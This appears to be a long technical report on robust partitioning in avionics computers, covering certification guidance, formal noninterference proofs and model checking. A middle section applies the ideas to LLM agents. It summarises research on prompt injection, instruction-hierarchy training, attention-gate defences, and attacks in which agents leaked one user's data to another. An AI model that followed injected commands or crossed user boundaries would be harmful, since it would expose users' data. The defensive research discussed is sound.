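Each mitigation may introduce another resource that needs protection. The timer stops an endless loop only if the log cannot reprogram the timer, so the timer needs its own row. The mitigation in that row might be to let only supervisor-mode software change the timer. This fails if the log can enter supervisor mode other than through the kernel's controlled calls. Engineers must continue the analysis until they reach hardware behaviour that they can verify directly or justify in some other way.

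Verification includes reviews, analysis, and tests that try to break a partition. Testers can try addresses at the edges of each memory region, but they cannot try every sequence of actions by a faulty program. The argument for memory protection therefore depends largely on explaining why the MMU blocks every write outside a partition's assigned memory, and the tests check that the hardware and configuration match that explanation.

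### One wrong entry in a table

Partitions depend on tables that define their memory, time windows and ports. A wrong entry, such as one that lets the logging application write to the displays' data, may go unnoticed for years, because it matters only when a bug makes the application write there.

EASA therefore wants applicants to treat configuration data like other parts of the software, at the same assurance level as the component that uses it. A Level A kernel needs Level A memory tables, including the entries for a Level D log. Applicants also need a process to keep software and configuration versions compatible after the aircraft enters service.

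Integrators may use tools to generate or check the tables. EASA warns that a tool could produce a wrong configuration that is hard to detect during later integration. If a tool could introduce or miss an error that nothing else would detect, the applicant must qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. Tool qualification levels (TQL) run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

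For a Level A component, a tool that generates the configuration needs TQL-1, while a tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-5. A checking tool needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to skip other verification or development work. Integrators therefore have a reason to put effort into an independent checker, because the generator may not need qualification if the checker would catch its mistakes.

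A checker can find overlapping windows, or two partitions with write access to the same memory, but it cannot detect from the tables alone that the integrator connected the left tank's fuel reading to the right tank's display. Someone has to compare each connection with what the application supplier asked for, which is part of Task 3.

### Credit for earlier evidence

A platform supplier wants to sell one product to several aircraft manufacturers without repeating all its certification work. DO-297 provides for "acceptance" for this purpose. According to the FAA, acceptance is the authority's acknowledgement, typically in a letter or on a stamped data sheet, that a module, application or system complies with its defined requirements. The supplier's customers can then use the acceptance as credit in later projects. Incremental acceptance also lets an integrator add a new application without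 having the existing ones accepted again. The FAA's 2013 guidance has a chapter on obtaining acceptance letters for components.

EASA rejects these letters because they do not fit its legal system. EASA can certify an aircraft type or a change to one, or authorise equipment under a European Technical Standard Order (ETSO). Credit from one aircraft's certification does not formally carry over to another. An applicant may still reuse the earlier evidence, but takes full responsibility for it. EASA may then agree to a reduced demonstration, for instance without repeating some software reviews.

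In Europe, only ETSO authorisations give formal credit. ETSO-2C153 covers a platform or module and gives credit for Task 1. ETSO-C214 covers applications already integrated on such a platform and gives credit for Tasks 2 and 3 as well. Neither shows that the equipment suits a particular aircraft. The applicant still has to show that it uses the partitioning, health monitoring and configuration as the manuals require, and that any unused functions cannot interfere.

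The FAA plans to adopt nearly the same approach. Its draft AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, would cancel the 2013 guidance. The draft follows EASA's text closely, drops the chapter on acceptance letters and offers formal credit through the equivalent US authorisations. The FAA released it on 4 May 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair companies.

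The FAA does not appear to have issued the final version by late November 2026. The draft was no longer listed in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, but its comment period had ended, so this does not show that the FAA had issued the final version. In Europe, EASA's online rulebook still has the 2018 text.

Both regulators find DO-297 inadequate on cybersecurity. EASA tells applicants to use whichever security standards apply to their project, as does the FAA in its draft. This gap matters because the partitioning argument mainly concerns accidents. A bug in the log might write to a random address once in many flights, whereas an attacker would look for a path the analysis missed and use it repeatedly.

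### Adding an application to an approved platform

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer wants to add a brake-temperature monitor to the computer that already runs the displays, the fuel program and the maintenance log. The monitor is at Level C and needs 10 milliseconds in every 100. It reads temperatures from the network and sends a warning to the displays. The integrator gives it the unused window from 70 to 80 milliseconds and leaves the other windows unchanged.

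The case for reusing old evidence depends on composability, the DO-297 term for the property that adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the existing applications. Robust partitioning makes this plausible, but the integrator still has to look for exceptions.

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Platform | Reused, if the new configuration stays within the usage domain |
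| Fuel program and maintenance log | Reused |
| Displays | Partly new, because they must show the brake warning |
| Brake monitor | New: Level C software evidence, resource needs and compliance with the usage domain |
| Configuration and integration | New for the changed entries, with fresh checks on the whole set |
| Environmental tests | Reused if they cover the heavier load |

The displays are an exception because the new application is meant to affect them. EASA recognises that independence between applications does not extend to functional links like this one. The displays' supplier has to add and test the warning, and decide what the pilots will see if the monitor stops sending data or sends an impossible temperature.

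The integrator then performs a change impact analysis, which EASA expects to cover resource allocation, the platform and the applications. Total processor use rises from 65 to 75 milliseconds in every 100, leaving 25 spare. The integrator checks that the monitor's memory does not overlap any other application's and that the other applications' table entries have not changed by accident. It also adds up the network messages from all four applications and compares the total with the platform's limit.

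The position of the new window matters too. The monitor stops at 80 milliseconds and the displays start again at 100, so a slow disk transfer has 20 milliseconds to finish. If the integrator put the monitor at 90 to 100, a late transfer could continue into the displays' window. The usage domain should rule this out, but the integrator has to confirm that it does.

EASA also expects applicants to qualify a platform under its expected environmental conditions while it runs its set of applications. If the processor was busy 65 percent of the time in the original heat tests and the applications will keep it busy 75 percent of the time, the integrator has to show that those tests also cover the higher load.

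The platform may also have known bugs that its supplier has left unfixed because they did no harm. Suppose one of them occasionally loses a message from a full queuing port. The bug is harmless while the three existing applications use only sampling ports, but it becomes a safety problem if the brake monitor uses a queuing port. EASA asks applicants to assess each open problem report for every aircraft function that uses the affected resource, and to verify that any workaround is properly in place.

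The earlier approval determines how much formal credit the manufacturer gets. If the computer and its three applications have an "open" ETSO-C214 authorisation, the manufacturer can claim credit for the platform and the unaffected applications. A "closed" authorisation does not support further IMA development. If EASA approved the computer only as part of an aircraft, the manufacturer can reuse the evidence under its own responsibility.

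Adding a larger application would require rechecking more of the evidence. The longest spare period is 30 milliseconds, so a program that needs 32 milliseconds without interruption would fit only if the integrator moved or shortened another window. If the integrator moved the fuel program's window, partitioning would still protect that program's memory, but the fuel supplier would have to recheck the program's response times, which it had calculated for the old schedule.

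### Where the argument can fail

The partitioning analysis can reach the wrong conclusion even if every row is correct, because the list may omit a shared resource. Engineers design many of their tests from the list, so they may never test the missing resource. For example, Rushby warned about processors that a user-mode program could halt because of a defect, which the designers of the partitioning might not know about. Multicore processors add shared caches and memory paths, and regulators have separate guidance for these processors, AC 20-193 and its European equivalent.

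Checklists and independent reviewers make an omission less likely. Comparing two runs can reveal that a neighbour has changed an application's timing even if nobody knows which resource carried the effect, but only for behaviour that testers try.

The argument also depends on a fixed configuration, or at least a small set that engineers have checked. If a computer could take on any combination of ten optional applications after another computer failed, there would be 1,024 combinations, each with its own totals for processor time, memory and messages. With composability, the integrator would not have to retest each application in every combination, but someone would still have to show that all the permitted combinations stay within the usage domain.

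A third assumption is that suppliers know their applications' needs in advance. A wrong estimate can harm other applications only where the platform relies on the estimate without enforcing it. If the brake monitor needs 14 milliseconds and its supplier asked for 10, the monitor will miss its deadlines, but the timer will still keep it from using the displays' time. Other applications could be affected if nothing stopped the monitor from sending more network messages than its supplier declared. Similarly, the builder of a language-model agent that chooses its tools as it runs may be unable to predict how many calls the agent will make, but the harness can still cap them.

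## Which parts of an agent system could serve as a partition

Engineers analyze partitioning in an aircraft computer by examining its shared resources one at a time, and they can do the same for the office assistant that serves sales, finance and personnel. For each resource, they need to know what controls access to it (the mediator), whether anything can bypass the mediator, and what the departments have to share.

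### The context window

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao et al., 2026) compares the context window to a computer's main memory and the harness to an operating system. But the context window has no equivalent of the memory tables that keep aircraft partitions apart.

This follows from how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer has components called attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. To process the latest token, a head scores every token so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from all of them. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token. If the window holds both finance's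 request for an invoice and the salesperson's note about a 15 percent discount, every token of the invoice may depend on the note.

Instructions and data also reach the model in the same form. Pant, Lohani and Kumar point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) that a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the operator's instructions or a stranger's web page. The harness adds markers to show which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool. But the markers are tokens too, so outside text can imitate them, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) notes. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that hide commands in text an agent will read.

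Models also seem to rely on the markers less than their developers intend. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whose text the model was processing. The training passages differed only in their markers, so the classifier could learn only what the markers changed. They then tested it on a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83 percent with all markers removed and 85 percent when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user, so the style of the text affected the result more than the markers did.

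Pant and colleagues argue that training cannot fully solve this. Suppose a piece of text is equally likely to come from a trusted or an untrusted source, and someone has to guess which from the model's internal representation of it. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.98, the best guess is wrong 1 percent of the time. The same content can also take endlessly many forms, and finite training cannot show that the model treats them all alike.

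The argument's weak point is that Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. The embeddings certainly overlap, since both kinds of text contain words like "the". They also exclude models that process the two kinds of text separately or strictly block attention between them, and systems in which outside software authorises the model's actions.

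### Attempts to build a boundary inside the model

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's ranking, the system's instructions come first, then the developer's, the user's and those in tool results. The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini against an automated attacker that kept searching for conflicting messages that worked. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so roughly one attack in eight still succeeded.

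*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the ranking in 32.9 to 97.8 percent of cases. The average was 84.6 percent when a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions, but 69.6 percent when the conflicting instruction came from a tool result. The lower figure matters more for agents because they receive web pages and documents as tool results.

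Part of the problem may be the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets lack conflicts between whole goals, which current models handle poorly. Builders can also try presenting untrusted text as the result of a made-up tool call, which should rank it lowest. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a small study, found that this had no benefit and often made things worse.

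Other researchers have changed the model itself. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues gave each word two embeddings, one for instructions and the other, rotated by 90 degrees, for data. The surrounding software chooses which to use, so an outsider cannot relabel data as instructions by imitating a marker. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated command in either the instructions or the data and checked whether the model followed it only when it was in the instructions. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

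In one ASIDE model, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. But a model can represent the difference and still follow a command in the data. With ASIDE, the average success rate of hidden commands across the models tested fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark, but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. These tests covered single exchanges without tools.

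The newest method puts an adjustable gate on each attention head. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the harness labels text as trusted or untrusted, and training determines how much each head reduces its attention to untrusted text. Heads involved in following instructions can largely stop attending to a web page, while others still attend to it so that the model can summarise it. When Shilov and colleagues trained attackers to keep rewriting hidden commands in search of ones that worked, the gates stopped most of the attacks. The table gives the best attacker's success rate. SecAlign is a leading defence that relies on training alone.

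| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still break through the gates on GPT-OSS-20B, but reaching a 50 percent success rate took about three times as much computation as it did without the gates. In the same study, a model using ASIDE completed only 10 percent of the tasks on one tool-use benchmark.

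The gates reduce attention to untrusted text without cutting it off. If a head gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to a user's request and a hidden command, a gate of 0.1 reduces the command's weight to 0.05. After the head rescales the weights to add up to 1, the command still has about 9 percent. A hard mask could set the weight to zero, but a model that masked untrusted text in every head could not read the web page at all. The gates also normally treat the model's own output as trusted, so if the model copies a hidden command into its working notes, they don't reduce attention to the copy.

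Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have prevented the mistaken invoice. The salesperson's note contains no command, and the assistant is right to treat it as data and use it. Ranking by source would not have helped either, because sales and finance are both users and have the same rank. These methods help against prompt injection, but they do not keep one user's information out of another's work.

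### Separate calls with separate contexts

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. If the harness leaves the salesperson's note out of the context window for finance's request, the note cannot influence the answer, however the model behaves. Giving each department its own model calls and contexts therefore creates a real boundary, which the harness enforces much as the kernel does on an aircraft computer. Engineers can inspect and test the harness like other software.

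The departments still share the model server, where requests processed in one batch can delay each other. They also share the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Ordinary requests do not change the weights, so the weights could carry information between departments only if the provider later trained on their conversations. OpenAI excludes conversations in its Team and Enterprise workspaces from training, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026).

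*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as a separate operating-system process with its own context, so the processor's memory protection keeps the agents' working data apart. Data can still pass through a few channels. An agent receives a task description and some settings when it starts, reads an input stream, writes output and error streams, and finishes with a status code from 0 to 255. The status code can carry very little information, but the output stream can carry any text, including a command that the next agent might follow. All the agents can also use the same files unless the operator separates them.

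Separate contexts make cooperation harder. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the apps connected to ChatGPT share one context by design, so a user can ask the model to compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app. In the office, a question such as "Which discounts has finance not yet approved?" likewise needs information from both sales and finance.

The harness could address this by running a separate call for each department and passing on only customer numbers and percentages in a fixed format. This resembles a port between aircraft partitions and has the same limits. A wrong percentage still gets through, just as a wrong fuel quantity does. If the approval depends on something the format leaves out, such as a promise to a customer, the assistant will miss it.

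### Memory stores

Separate contexts provide little isolation if a shared memory store puts each department's notes into the others' contexts. *Isolated but Exposed* found that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory system for agents, keeps all users' records in the same storage and filters each search by user.

A separate store for each department is easier to justify, because a search of finance's store can return only the records in it. With a filter, engineers have to check every piece of code that reads the storage, since one unfiltered search could return anyone's records. In both designs, the harness must supply the user's identity, because a misleading message could make the model name the wrong person. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes moving such checks from individual applications into one service that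 all agents have to use.

Some records have to be shared, such as the list of public holidays. In *AIM* (2026), each record is either public or private, and only its creator can change or delete it, so personnel can publish the holiday list and sales can't overwrite it. But if the salesperson's note about the discount is public, the filter will correctly pass it to finance.

A more detailed label could prevent this. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, the sources it came from and the actions it can justify. The harness would build each context for one owner and one set of tasks, and would need the owner's permission to combine two. A note labelled for the trade fair would then stay out of finance's invoices. A summary could be used only where all its sources could, which is a form of information-flow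 control.

Hu and colleagues' design also tracks corrections. Each piece of memory has a counter that goes up when its owner corrects or withdraws it, and each summary records the counter values of its sources. If the salesperson corrects the discount, the harness can detect that a summary used the old version, even if the summary comes from a backup. The design does not guarantee that summaries are accurate or that readable content stays confidential, and Hu and colleagues have not yet built it. It would also depend on correct labels, and the salesperson might label the discount for company-wide use.

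Labels on whole records work badly when one record contains information for different people. A family member might be allowed to know the time of a patient's appointment but not the test results. If both are in one note, such as "Tuesday at 10, to discuss the abnormal scan", a filter can only release or withhold the whole note. Someone could split the note in advance, or the model could decide what to reveal.

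*GateMem* (2026) tested how well agents make such decisions, with 2,218 questions about 91 long histories from medical, office, school and household settings. The agents knew who was asking and what the access rules were. They had to give useful answers, withhold protected information and forget what users had asked them to delete, and no method did all three well. Putting the entire history into the context window often gave the best overall result, but it was expensive and left the model as the only thing protecting one person's information from another.

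### Tools, files and credentials

Tools are ordinary programs, so engineers can isolate them with established methods. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how IronClaw, an agent designed for security, runs tools as WebAssembly programs that can use only a workspace folder and an approved list of web addresses. However, IronClaw does not apply this sandbox to tools it reaches through a separate tool server.

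The harness also needs a reliable tool registry, which maps each tool's name to a program. If an add-on can replace the program behind a trusted name, the agent will run the replacement with the original's permissions. Pirch and colleagues recommend a registry that cannot change while the agent runs. An aircraft integrator similarly fixes the connections between ports before flight.

Separate credentials for each department allow the file server to check access outside the agent. If the assistant uses one company-wide account, the server cannot distinguish one department's requests from another's. If the harness instead uses finance's credentials for finance's requests, the server will deny access to personnel's files even if the model requests them. The harness has to keep the credentials away from the model and choose the right ones for each request.

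Many existing safeguards are easier to bypass. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentKernel* that even the most capable products for controlling agents run in the same process as the agent. Developers often add safeguards as optional hooks, which may check the details of a tool call but miss what the tool does afterwards, such as starting another program. Zou and colleagues propose a mandatory layer that checks identities, inputs, memory and tool use. Rushby's argument that a faulty program cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits applies to agents as well as aircraft.

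### What two surveys found

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems, treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. They studied IronClaw, OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, four agents that people can run on their own computers. None of them deliberately isolated one task from another. Results from different tools went into the same context, where one tool's output could affect how the agent used the next. Summarising a long context sometimes removed earlier results, but only as a side effect.

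The researchers then tried 16 attacks, mostly with default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. In all four agents, one user could obtain data from another user's session. NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent in a sandbox, blocked four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets, but none of the five on the isolation between users or between add-ons. Its sandbox protects the host computer from the agent, but all the agent's users share that sandbox, much as if an aircraft computer ran all its applications in one partition.

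Most of these tests used a single model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, they failed to obtain another user's data within their budget. A more resistant model makes such a leak less likely, but IronClaw itself would still have allowed it. The study did not cover agents that a provider hosts and controls more tightly.

In July 2026, Jing, Hu and colleagues, in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), organised earlier research around five boundaries:

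- **User and agent:** a user's text should not gain the authority of the operator's instructions.
- **Agent and tool:** a tool's description or output should not take control of the agent.
- **Agent and execution:** something should check the agent's decisions before they become actions.
- **Agent and agent:** one agent should not treat another's messages as trusted by default.
- **System and environment:** outside content and events should not gain control of the system as a whole.

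Jing and colleagues classify each failure by the boundary it crosses first and trace how it spreads. They suggest that dividing memory and limiting privileges may protect groups of agents more durably than filtering prompts. The five boundaries do not include one between two users of the same agent, which sales and finance need. The table below applies the analysis to that boundary.

| Resource | Mediator | Strongest available separation | What still passes through |
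|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | None inside the window | Separate model calls and contexts for each department | Anything the harness copies from one context to another |
| Model weights | The provider's training process | Weights that stay fixed, with no training on conversations | Nothing from one request to another |
| Memory store | The code that searches and updates it | A separate store for each department | Records shared on purpose, including mistaken ones |
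| Tools and files | The operating system or sandbox | A separate sandbox and folder for each department | Shared files and the results that tools return |
| Tool registry | The harness | A list that cannot change while the agent runs | Faults in a tool that several departments use |
| Outside accounts | The outside service | Separate credentials with only the necessary permissions | Changes to records that several departments can edit |
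| Model server | The server's scheduler | A separate server for each department | Delays on any network the servers share |

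## Proofs that an operating system kernel keeps partitions apart

A proof can cover everything a faulty program might do, but engineers first have to define mathematically what it means for one partition not to affect another. Most proofs about partitioning kernels use some version of noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in the early 1980s for computer security.

### Deleting one partition's actions

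Suppose partitions A and B share a computer. Let *w* be the full sequence of instructions that the computer executes for both of them, in order. Let purge(*w*, A) be the same sequence with all of A's instructions deleted, and let view(*w*, B) be everything B can observe after the computer has executed *w*. Partition A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

view(*w*, B) = view(purge(*w*, A), B)

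This resembles the comparison in the Alternative Gold Standard, but it covers every possible sequence instead of the runs that testers choose.

*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998) gives an example of a partitioning violation. Two programs, A and B, each read a sensor, add 1 and send the result to an actuator. B reads 7 and should send 8, and A reads 12 and should send 13. By mistake, both programs store their results at memory location 1001.

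If each program finishes before the other starts, both results are correct. But suppose A runs after B has stored its 8 and before B has sent it. A overwrites the 8 with 13, and B sends 13. Without A's instructions, B would have sent 8, so the equation fails for this sequence. A test that only ran the programs one after the other would not reveal the mistake.

### Channels that engineers meant to open

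Strict noninterference, like a literal reading of the Alternative Gold Standard, forbids even intended messages, such as a fuel quantity sent to the displays. One remedy is to exempt permitted messages from the equation, though Di Vito warned that this could exempt too much of the system's behaviour. Security researchers also developed "intransitive" versions of noninterference, in which A may affect C through B but not directly.

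Engineers at Rockwell Collins and the US Department of Defense chose to list the permitted effects. In the model of Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003), in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, the computer's memory consists of named segments. For each segment *s*, a list called dia(*s*) contains the segments that may directly affect it. The theorem compares two states of the computer that meet three conditions:

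- The same partition is running in both.
- Segment *s* has the same value in both.
- Every segment that belongs to the running partition and appears in dia(*s*) has the same value in both.

If these conditions hold, *s* must also have the same value in both states after the computer takes one step. Everything else may differ, so nothing else can have influenced *s*.

Suppose the displays have an inbox, and the only outside segment in dia(inbox) is the fuel program's outbox. While the fuel program runs, the contents of its outbox can affect the inbox, but its private data can't. While the maintenance log runs, none of its data can affect the inbox. The inbox may still change by itself, which allows for counters and for sensor data that arrives independently.

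To show that other proofs could build on this theorem, Greve and colleagues used it to verify a simple firewall. One partition removes sensitive data and writes the rest to another partition's inbox. They assumed that the first partition does this correctly and that no other partition can write to the second. The theorem then implies that the second partition never receives sensitive data if it starts without any.

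The theorem does not cover the software that sets permissions at start-up, so a wrong entry in dia(*s*) is as dangerous as a wrong entry in a memory table.

### Proofs about simplified designs

Di Vito compared the shared computer with separate computers, much as Rushby's original Gold Standard does. An application's instructions must produce the same results, including intermediate ones, when it runs with the other applications as when it runs alone. The example with the shared memory location fails this requirement because B's instructions produce 7, 8 and 13 on the shared computer but 7, 8 and 8 when B runs alone.

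He proved this property for three simplified designs, using PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. In the first, every piece of memory belongs to at most one application, and applications can't communicate. The proof shows that partitioning holds if every instruction reads and writes only memory that its application may use. The faulty example breaks this rule because location 1001 belongs to both programs.

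The second design adds processor registers, which the kernel saves and restores at each switch, so the proof has to track whether an application's current values are in the processor or in the kernel's storage. It needs about 30 supporting results, compared with about 10 for the first design.

In the third design, applications exchange messages through kernel calls. Di Vito could not compare this design with completely separate computers, because those computers would never receive each other's messages. In his model, each application has its own memory, but all of them share one message store. The proof shows that a call can affect only the store and the caller's own memory, so a message from the fuel program to the displays cannot damage the log.

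This comparison would miss a kernel that mixed up messages inside the store, because both sides use the same store. Di Vito developed a separate model for that problem. His designs also leave out time partitioning, and none combines shared registers with messages. The designs help engineers identify the rules a kernel must enforce, but a programmer could still make a mistake when writing the kernel.

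The rules themselves can also be wrong. Yongwang Zhao and colleagues later modelled ARINC 653's communication services in Isabelle, another proof-checking program. They found that some services, as the standard described them, could leak information, and had to change them in their model to complete the proof. They also confirmed the flaws in two open-source kernels.

A service such as a queuing port can leak information. If a sender gets an error when the queue is full, the error reveals whether the receiver has been collecting its messages, so information flows backwards through a channel meant to go one way. A slow receiver can also delay a sender that waits for space, so such a flaw can matter for safety as well as secrecy.

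### Including time in the guarantee

SRI International's *Formally Verified Hardware Encapsulation Mechanism for Security, Integrity, and Safety* (2002) includes a theorem from Collins engineers that is close to the Alternative Gold Standard and covers time as well as memory. They called the property invariant performance, meaning that a partition's behaviour depends only on its initial state and its inputs.

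The formal version compares two configurations of the same computer. In both configurations, one partition starts with the same memory, inputs and place in the schedule, while the other partitions may contain different software. The theorem requires that partition to produce the same outputs at the same times in both, down to the processor's clock cycle.

An earlier proof, of a small kernel called KIT, instead compared each partition with an imaginary computer whose clock ticked only while the partition was running. Developers cannot test their software on such a machine, which is also the drawback of the original Gold Standard.

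The guarantee is weak in that it does not require any partition to run. A computer that never runs any of its partitions satisfies it, because none of them can affect another. Someone has to show separately that each application gets enough processor time.

The engineers applied the idea to Schultz, a simple system consisting of a Collins processor, a partition management unit and a short kernel. The management unit checks memory accesses and has timers for switching partitions. Even with a fixed schedule, one partition could delay the next, because the processor responds to a timer only between instructions. If a partition was executing a slow instruction when its window ended, the next would have to wait for that instruction to finish.

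Schultz therefore uses two timers. The first signals the processor to stop the current partition, and the second holds back the next partition until a fixed clock cycle. The gap between them is long enough for the slowest case, so the next partition starts at the same moment whatever the previous partition was doing. This wastes a few cycles at each switch.

SRI International reports that it has completed a proof of memory protection and time separation for Schultz, which includes 900 smaller proofs. The proof covers a detailed model of the processor, the management unit and the kernel's machine instructions. Partitions in Schultz do not share devices through the kernel, so the proof does not cover such sharing, which is a common source of interference in larger systems.

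### The AAMP7 processor

Rockwell Collins first used a partition management unit outside the processor and then designed it into the AAMP7 chip, according to *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003). The AAMP7 separates partitions with its own microcode, the low-level instructions a processor uses to carry out machine instructions. The chip therefore does much of what a separate kernel would do on other processors.

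In *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*, Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004) report a proof that the AAMP7 satisfies a version of the 2003 separation theorem. The proof covers space partitioning. It applies to a model of about 3,000 lines, which the engineers wrote by hand to match all the microcode that runs with memory protection turned off. They first proved the theorem for a more abstract model and then proved that the detailed model corresponds to the abstract one.

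A computer checked these proofs, but people had to check that the model matched the microcode. An evaluation team from the US National Security Agency (NSA) did this in March 2004. The engineers gave the team cross-references between the microcode and the model, along with a tool that finds every microcode sequence running without memory protection.

They had also made the model easy to compare with the microcode, even where this made the proof harder. For example, the model treats memory as the microcode's programmers do, as one long row of addresses that can only be read or written. The proof then has to show that different data structures in this row never overlap. Greve and colleagues thought the harder proof was worthwhile because a computer could recheck it in about four hours, while people had to judge whether the model was accurate. The evaluators spent most of their time on that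 judgement.

The NSA later certified a version of the chip, the AAMP7G, for separating information at different security levels, partly on the basis of a formal proof.

### seL4's source code

A proof about a model of a kernel does not rule out programming errors in the real kernel. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reduced this risk by proving information-flow security for the 8,830 lines of C code in seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. Their proof uses an intransitive form of noninterference and assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious.

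The information-flow proof relied on two earlier proofs. The first, which took about 25 person-years, showed that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways its abstract specification allows. The second, which *seL4 Enforces Integrity* describes, showed that the kernel limits what each program can change, the property closest to space partitioning. The information-flow proof showed that the kernel also limits what each program can learn, and therefore what its behaviour can depend on.

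Murray and colleagues proved the new property for the specification and then used the first proof to extend it to the C code. This is hard because a specification can leave choices open. Suppose it lets the kernel return either 1 or 2 to a program. The C code could return 1 when a neighbour's secret is even and 2 when it is odd. Both answers satisfy the specification, but the program learns whether the secret is even or odd. The researchers therefore had to remove every choice that a program could observe from the specification.

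This part took 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The information-flow proofs took 26, and a scheduler with fixed windows for each partition took the other two. Apart from the new scheduler, the C code needed only one minor change, which made verification simpler.

The work revealed unexpected ways for partitions to affect each other. For instance, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. If two partitions held references to the same object, one partition deleting its reference would delete the object only if the other no longer had one. The researchers solved this by requiring an extra reference that no partition can delete. As a result, communication channels between partitions have to stay in place after start-up.

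Interrupts from devices could also carry information between partitions. The proof requires the system to turn off every interrupt except the timer's, so programs have to check their devices regularly instead. Rushby had recommended this as one way to protect time partitioning.

The proof also assumes that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and that devices do not use direct memory access. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with an extra register that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear that register between partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof could still hold, because its mathematical model would not include the register.

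The seL4 proof's most important omission for aircraft is timing. Because seL4 turns off interrupts during most kernel work, a partition that made a long kernel call just before its window ended could delay the start of the next partition. Shared caches, which keep recently used data close to the processor, could also make one partition's speed depend on another's activity.

Murray and colleagues suggested refusing kernel calls near the end of a window, and clearing or dividing the caches. They left the choice to the system's builders because each measure reduces performance. The proof is strong evidence for space partitioning, but without such measures the system may still violate time partitioning.

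Later research on *time protection* has tried to include these effects in the proof. The kernel divides or clears any hardware that keeps traces of earlier activity, and makes every switch take the same amount of time. In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of this for a general model of an operating system, but it did not cover seL4's C code. The method also needs a processor that lets the kernel control all the hardware state that could affect timing.

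### How model checking found an error in DEOS

Model checking is more automatic than the proofs described so far. Engineers describe a system with a limited number of states, and a program searches those states for one that breaks a stated rule. The program shows the steps that lead to any violation it finds. If it checks every state and finds no violation, the result is a proof that the system, as described, follows the rule.

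NASA and Honeywell researchers tried to verify that DEOS, a Honeywell operating system for business and regional aircraft, keeps partitions apart. According to Cofer and Rangarajan's *Event-Triggered Environments for Verification of Real-Time Systems* (2003), DEOS hosts primary flight controls, autopilots and displays, and is certified to Level A. It gives each thread, a separately scheduled part of a program, a budget of processor time for each period, instead of using ARINC 653's fixed windows. Threads with shorter periods run first, and programs can create and delete threads while the system runs.

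During development of the DEOS kernel, Honeywell's extensive testing missed an error in time partitioning, which engineers found by inspecting the code and then corrected. *Verifying Time Partitioning in the DEOS Scheduling Kernel* (Penix, Visser and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment to see whether a model checker could have found the error. Honeywell gave the NASA team about 1,500 of the kernel's 10,000 lines without telling them what the error was.

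The error appeared in a system with a main thread and two user threads. The main thread could use 5 of every 20 units of time, and each user thread could use 20 of every 60. Together they could use 55 of every 60 units, leaving 5 spare. But when a user thread deleted itself, the kernel immediately returned its budget to the main thread, even if the deleted thread had already used most of its time for that period.

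| Time | What runs |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Main thread |
| 5–20 | User thread 1, which then deletes itself |
| 20–32 | Main thread, whose budget is now 12 in every 20 |
| 32–40 | User thread 2 |
| 40–52 | Main thread |
| 52–60 | User thread 2 |

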